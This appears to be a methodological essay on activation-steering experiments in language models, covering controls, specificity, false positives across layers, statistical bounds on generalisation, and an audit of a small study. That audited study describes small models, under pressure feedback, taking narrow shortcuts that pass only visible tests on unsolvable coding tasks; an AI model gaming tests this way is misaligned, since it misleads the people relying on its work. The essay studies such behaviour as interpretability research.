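| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The same edits had earlier changed the models' choices between two fixed answers, but in free text, only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering against hallucination increased hallucination.

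## What one steering experiment can support

A typical steering paper reports that one edit changed the output on one task, at the layer where the edit worked best. People base very different claims on results of this kind, and each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to this edit | Compare steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts |
| The effect is specific to this direction | Add random vectors, and vectors for other tasks, of the same length |
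| The edit works at the natural scale | Make the edit no larger than the change the model itself makes |
| The model needs this site in ordinary running | Remove the direction or component without steering, and compare with a matched removal |
| The result holds at other layers, positions and tasks | Repeat the experiment on sites and tasks fixed in advance |
| The result holds universally | Sample tasks and models at random from a wide, stated range, and report every failure |

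Comparing steered with unsteered runs shows only that the model's behaviour is sensitive to the edit under the conditions tested. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out, an edit that makes a model refuse may still fail on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round refusals).

Statistical significance does not establish specificity either, because many unrelated edits may also have a significant effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain their own decisions, reports that swapping in activations from another prompt in Qwen3-8B had an effect clearly different from zero but 10 to 100 times below the threshold for specificity. Random vectors are the easiest control to pass. In their theory-of-mind study, Sahin and colleagues added a harder one by shuffling their steering vectors among the heads, so that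 each head received a real vector meant for another.

Many steering vectors pass some of these tests and fail others. The function vectors for past tense and Spanish, for example, changed the answers but did not work at the natural scale.

### A behaviour with two routes

Suppose that a model refuses a request if it detects either a dangerous topic (route A) or a hostile user (route B):

| Route A | Route B | Does the model refuse? |
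|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No |
| On | Off | Yes |
| Off | On | Yes |
| On | On | Yes |

A researcher takes a harmless prompt, for which both routes are off, and switches on route A by steering. The model refuses, so route A is sufficient for refusal. But it isn't necessary, because a hostile user can still trigger a refusal when route A is off. It also isn't unique, because switching on route B would have caused a refusal too. The experiment compares the top two rows of the table and gives no information about the other two.

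A removal test can also mislead here. If every test prompt is a polite request about weapons, removing route A stops all the refusals, and the route looks necessary for refusal in general. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that such results apply only to the range of prompts tested. In real models, backup routes often compensate only partly. The guide cites a study in which other components made up for about 70 per cent of a removed component's effect. The remaining 30 per cent was large enough to detect, but a researcher who treated it as the whole effect would underestimate the component's normal contribution.

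A site can also be necessary without being a good place to steer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looked for components that a vision-language model uses to recognise emotions, and tested them on 280 new examples. Removing the fear components lowered the model's recognition rate for fear by 12.9 percentage points and changed the average rate for the other emotions by only 0.5 points. Removing the sadness components lowered the rate for sadness by 5.7 points, but no steering strength produced usable results for sadness.

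Researchers have long used successful edits to confirm that they have found the right site. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't show that the site is necessary for the change or the best place to make it. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with differences in means made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same method worked much less well on random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

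Wang and Veitch's next experiments weaken this apparent evidence that the chosen heads are where the model handles truthfulness. Instead of computing the edits from averages, they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Trained edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads, but trained edits to random heads were often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

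The trained edits were more flexible than ordinary steering vectors. Their direction was limited to what the chosen heads could write, but their strength could depend on the output of every head in the layer. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about what a difference in means can do at a random site. It shows that an edit at one site, even a very small one, can succeed while edits elsewhere work equally well.

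*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that steering selected heads in three vision-language models improved their answers about directional relations between objects. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. This matches Wang and Veitch's comparison before they trained the edits, so it does not contradict their result, though it may seem to. It shows that one steering method works better on the selected heads, but not whether a different edit to other heads would work too.

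The direction of a steering vector may be more distinctive than the site where it is added. Sinii and colleagues trained three vectors for mathematical reasoning at each of two layers, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, although Jacob and Turner had earlier found perpendicular vectors that performed about equally well.

### One task and many layers

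Let $p$ be the share of tasks in some large collection on which steering works. If a researcher draws $n$ tasks at random and steering works on all of them, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of successes would have a probability of 5 per cent:

$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tasks tried, all successful | Lower bound on the share of tasks (per cent) |
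|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 10 | 74 |
| 20 | 86 |
| 59 | 95 |

One success on one random task is compatible with steering failing on 95 per cent of tasks. Setting a lower bound of 95 per cent on steering's success rate takes 59 successes in a row on random tasks, and no finite number of successes can raise the bound to 100 per cent. In the largest survey of character traits, Zeng, Emami and Choi steered Qwen3-8B successfully in 28 of 29 attempts. That would give a lower bound of about 85 per cent if the traits had been chosen at random, but they were not. Even if they had been, the bound would not apply to arithmetic.

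Searching for the best layer creates a separate problem. Suppose that steering has no real effect at any layer of a 28-layer model, and that a researcher tests each layer with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76 .$$

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the tests are not independent, and the overall risk of a false positive is probably lower than it would be if they were. Testing each layer at a threshold of about 0.18 per cent instead of 5 per cent would bring the overall risk back to 5 per cent.

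*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of this problem. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some patterns of activation across its layers still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, gives a case from a trained model, Phi. It tested many attention heads, and one seemed to contribute more to the wrong answers than any other component. Removing that head had only a small effect, which disappeared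 when the researchers repeated the run.

Held-out prompts solve the problem of searching many layers. If a researcher chooses the layer on one set of prompts and tests only that layer on new ones, there is a single test, and the risk of a false positive is 5 per cent again. But new prompts for the same task do not make the sample of tasks any larger. Suppose that the effect of steering varies between tasks with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and between prompts within a task with standard deviation $\sigma_q$. With $T$ random tasks and $m$ prompts for each, the standard error of the average effect is

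$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Tm}} .$$

If $\sigma_t$ is 20 percentage points and $\sigma_q$ is 40, one task with 100 prompts gives a standard error of 20.4 points. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 only reduces it to 20.0. Spreading the original 100 prompts over 20 tasks reduces it to 6.0.

Psychologists have made the same mistake, according to *The generalizability crisis*. They routinely treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a larger population, but few treat the tasks and materials that way, even though they clearly intend their conclusions to apply to other tasks.

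The bound of 5 per cent also assumes that the researcher picked the task at random. Researchers often pick a task because steering works on it, and then even this weak bound no longer holds. If steering worked on only 5 per cent of tasks, a researcher who tried 14 would have a better than even chance of finding at least one success. Choosing a task where steering works can be sensible when the aim is to study how steering works. Shih and colleagues chose their function-vector settings this way, and they state that their experiment does not test how often steering succeeds.

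### An audit of a small study

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) studied how the emotional tone of feedback affects two small models, Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 2B. The models received coding tasks that no program can solve, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time without a loop. After a first attempt, they received feedback in one of several tones. The calm feedback asked for the most truthful answer, while the pressure feedback said that only the visible tests mattered and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable.

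The feedback clearly changed what the models wrote. In the 2B model, 15 of 20 replies contained honest language after calm feedback, compared with 2 of 20 after pressure. But the pressure message also gives permission to cheat, so the difference may have little to do with emotion. The scoring also relies on keywords that appear in the feedback itself. "Cannot" and "general case", which count as honest, appear in the calm message, while "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which count as signs of cheating, appear in the pressure message. A model could therefore score as honest or dishonest just by repeating the feedback.

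For the steering experiment, Usman took the difference in means between pressure and calm feedback and scaled it to length 1. He used layer 23, the last of 24, because the two means were furthest apart there. He then added or subtracted 4 times this vector at the last token of four prompts, each of which asked the model to choose between option A and option B, the shortcut. The table gives the average probability of choosing B, in per cent.

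| Model | Not steered | Steered towards pressure | Steered towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15.8 | 11.8 | 27.2 |
| 2B | 51.8 | 58.7 | 44.8 |

The 2B model moved in the expected direction and the 0.8B model in the opposite one. Usman calls the experiment a pilot and says that four prompts may be too few to reveal a stable effect. Counting directions could not have given a significant result with four prompts, because the probability of all four moving as expected by chance is 1 in 16, or 6.25 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

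The choice of layer is a more serious problem. Like the last-layer vector for mathematics, the edit can only change the scores of the output words directly. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the unembedding rows for the two letters (with the fixed weights of the final normalisation included), $\hat v$ the steering vector, and $r$ the factor by which the normalisation divides. The gap between the logits of B and A after the edit is

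$$\frac{(w_B - w_A)\cdot h + \alpha\,(w_B - w_A)\cdot \hat v}{r(h + \alpha \hat v)} .$$

The edit adds the same term to the numerator on every prompt, regardless of what the letters stand for. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the vector therefore makes the letter B more likely on all four prompts or less likely on all four. If option A had been the shortcut, the same edit would have had the opposite effect on how often the models chose the shortcut. The four prompts therefore provide little more evidence than one, and the models may disagree only because the vector happened to make B more likely in one and A more likely in the other. Swapping the options on half the prompts would have revealed this letter bias.

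The distance between the averages was also a poor guide to which layer matters. Among the seven tones that Usman compared with calm feedback in the 0.8B model, pressure produced the smallest distance at layer 23 (24.1) but the most replies with signs of cheating (11 of 20), while urgency produced the largest distance (41.0) but only 3 such replies. The distances were below 2.5 at all earlier layers. The jump at layer 23 may come from the software, because the library Usman used usually returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation, which can greatly change their scale.

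For the same reason, it is hard to compare the size of the edit with the natural distance between pressure and calm. Usman reports this distance as 18.2 in the 2B model and 34.2 in a separate run of the 0.8B model. If these figures are taken at face value, a strength of 4 is only 12 to 22 per cent of the natural distance.

The steering experiment supports the claim that this edit changed two models' answers to four prompts. It did not test random vectors for comparison, so we cannot say that the effect was specific to the direction. It also did not test removing the direction, so we cannot say that either model uses the direction when it cheats. Usman makes modest claims about emotions but does conclude that small models contain "control directions" that respond to the prompt. The evidence for control is weak, since the vector moved one model the wrong way.

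### What a single result can settle

In its universal form, the residual-stream view says that for every behaviour $b$ there is some edit $v$, from a class of permitted edits $V$, that controls it:

$$\forall b\ \ \exists v \in V:\ v \text{ controls } b$$

One success is enough to refute the claim that no such edit exists for a particular behaviour. For example, Sinii and colleagues showed in two models that adding one fixed trained vector could recover most of the benefit of fine-tuning on mathematics, which could reasonably have been doubted before. They didn't need a random sample of tasks to show this.

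One failure can refute the universal claim, but only if the researchers have covered the whole class $V$. They can't do that if $V$ contains every vector at every layer, but they can if the claim is narrower. Suppose the claim is that, for every behaviour, adding a difference in means at some single layer, at its natural scale, moves the behaviour in the intended direction. In a 28-layer model, a researcher can test all 28 vectors on one behaviour, and if all of them clearly fail, the claim is false. This result would not count against trained vectors or edits at several layers.

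A null result also has to be precise enough to be informative. Quirke shows how to report one. His 32 failed attempts to switch Qwen between addition and subtraction give an upper limit of

$$1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

for the true success rate, using a two-sided 95 per cent interval. He had decided beforehand that a rate of 30 per cent would count as a meaningful effect, so the experiment rules out an effect of that size for this direction, layer and range of strengths. With 5 attempts instead of 32, the upper limit would have been 52 per cent, and the same result would have ruled out very little.

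Quirke also set conditions for counting a failure as evidence. For example, the model had to solve enough of the problems without steering, and at least one steering strength had to change the output noticeably while leaving answers intact when the vector matched the operation already in the prompt. A version of the experiment on Llama failed its checks before he steered it, so he treated it as no evidence either way. Even in Qwen, the experiment did not test whether any edit at the chosen layer could have switched the operation.

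### A study that would test the universal claim

A decisive study would begin with a precise claim. The researchers might claim that, for at least 95 per cent of the tasks in a large public list, adding one vector to the stream at one layer achieves at least half the effect of a good prompt, while lowering accuracy on unrelated tests by no more than 2 points. The list should cover different kinds of behaviour, including tone, refusal, factual recall, arithmetic and the use of information from earlier in a conversation. Before steering, the researchers would exclude tasks where the model has no room to change, then sample at random from the rest.

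Researchers would need at least 59 tasks, and a single failure among 59 would leave the claim unproven. Allowing for one failure requires 93 tasks, and allowing for two requires 124. The researchers would have to fix the number in advance, because adding tasks after each failure until the result looks good would invalidate the bound. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology responded to its own run of false positives with preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. Here the plan would include the tasks, the measures and the rule for choosing layers and strengths.

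On each task, the study would compare edits to the stream with edits to attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, at one position and at several. A simple comparison of the largest effects would favour the stream, because a late stream vector already contains the output of earlier components. This advantage can be large. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) measured the effects of replacing three selected heads and one later site in the stream. Across four models, the stream site accounted for 97.8 to 99.95 per cent of the sum of the squared effects.

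The comparison should therefore be at matched damage. For each kind of site $s$, the researchers would find the largest effect that stays within a fixed loss of ability $D$:

$$E_s(D) = \max_{\alpha}\ \{\text{effect}_s(\alpha) : \text{damage}_s(\alpha) \le D\}$$

They would also make the reverse comparison, by finding the least damage needed to reach a fixed effect at each site. Suppose that steering heads raises a behaviour by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while steering the stream raises the behaviour by 30 points and lowers accuracy by 4. We cannot tell which is better until we know how much steering the stream raises the behaviour when accuracy falls by only 1 point. The measure of damage must include the quality of the text as well as test scores. When Genadi and colleagues steered several MLP layers against sycophancy, the model sometimes produced nonsense such as "Einstein,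 but Einstein...".

A comparison between kinds of site should give each the same number of trial settings and edit the same number of layers at similar depths. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that, in its first version, removing concept directions at several chosen layers seemed much more effective than a control. But the control edited only one layer, much closer to the start of the network. When the number and depth of the layers were matched, the difference shrank about tenfold and was no longer consistent across models.

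The controls would include random vectors, vectors for other tasks and random sets of components. If the researchers train their edits, they should train the random ones to the same extent, since Wang and Veitch's random heads looked useless until they were trained that way. The final measurements would use prompts that were not used to choose the settings.

Even if steering clearly worked better at one kind of site, that would not decide between the two views, because many edits to heads are equivalent to edits to the stream. The study would also need to test the models without steering. For each task, it would remove the direction from the stream in one set of runs and the most important heads or neurons in another, with matched random removals for comparison. If the residual-stream view is right, removing the direction should eliminate the behaviour on nearly every task, and later components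 should respond to a steered value as they do to a natural one. If the component view is right, the heads and neurons that matter should differ between tasks, and on some tasks no single direction should be necessary.

Finally, the researchers would repeat this in several models of different families and sizes, and report the results for each model separately. Success on 59 tasks in Qwen would provide no observations of Llama. Models that share an architecture or training data are not independent, so five versions of Qwen would be much weaker evidence about language models in general than five models from different developers.
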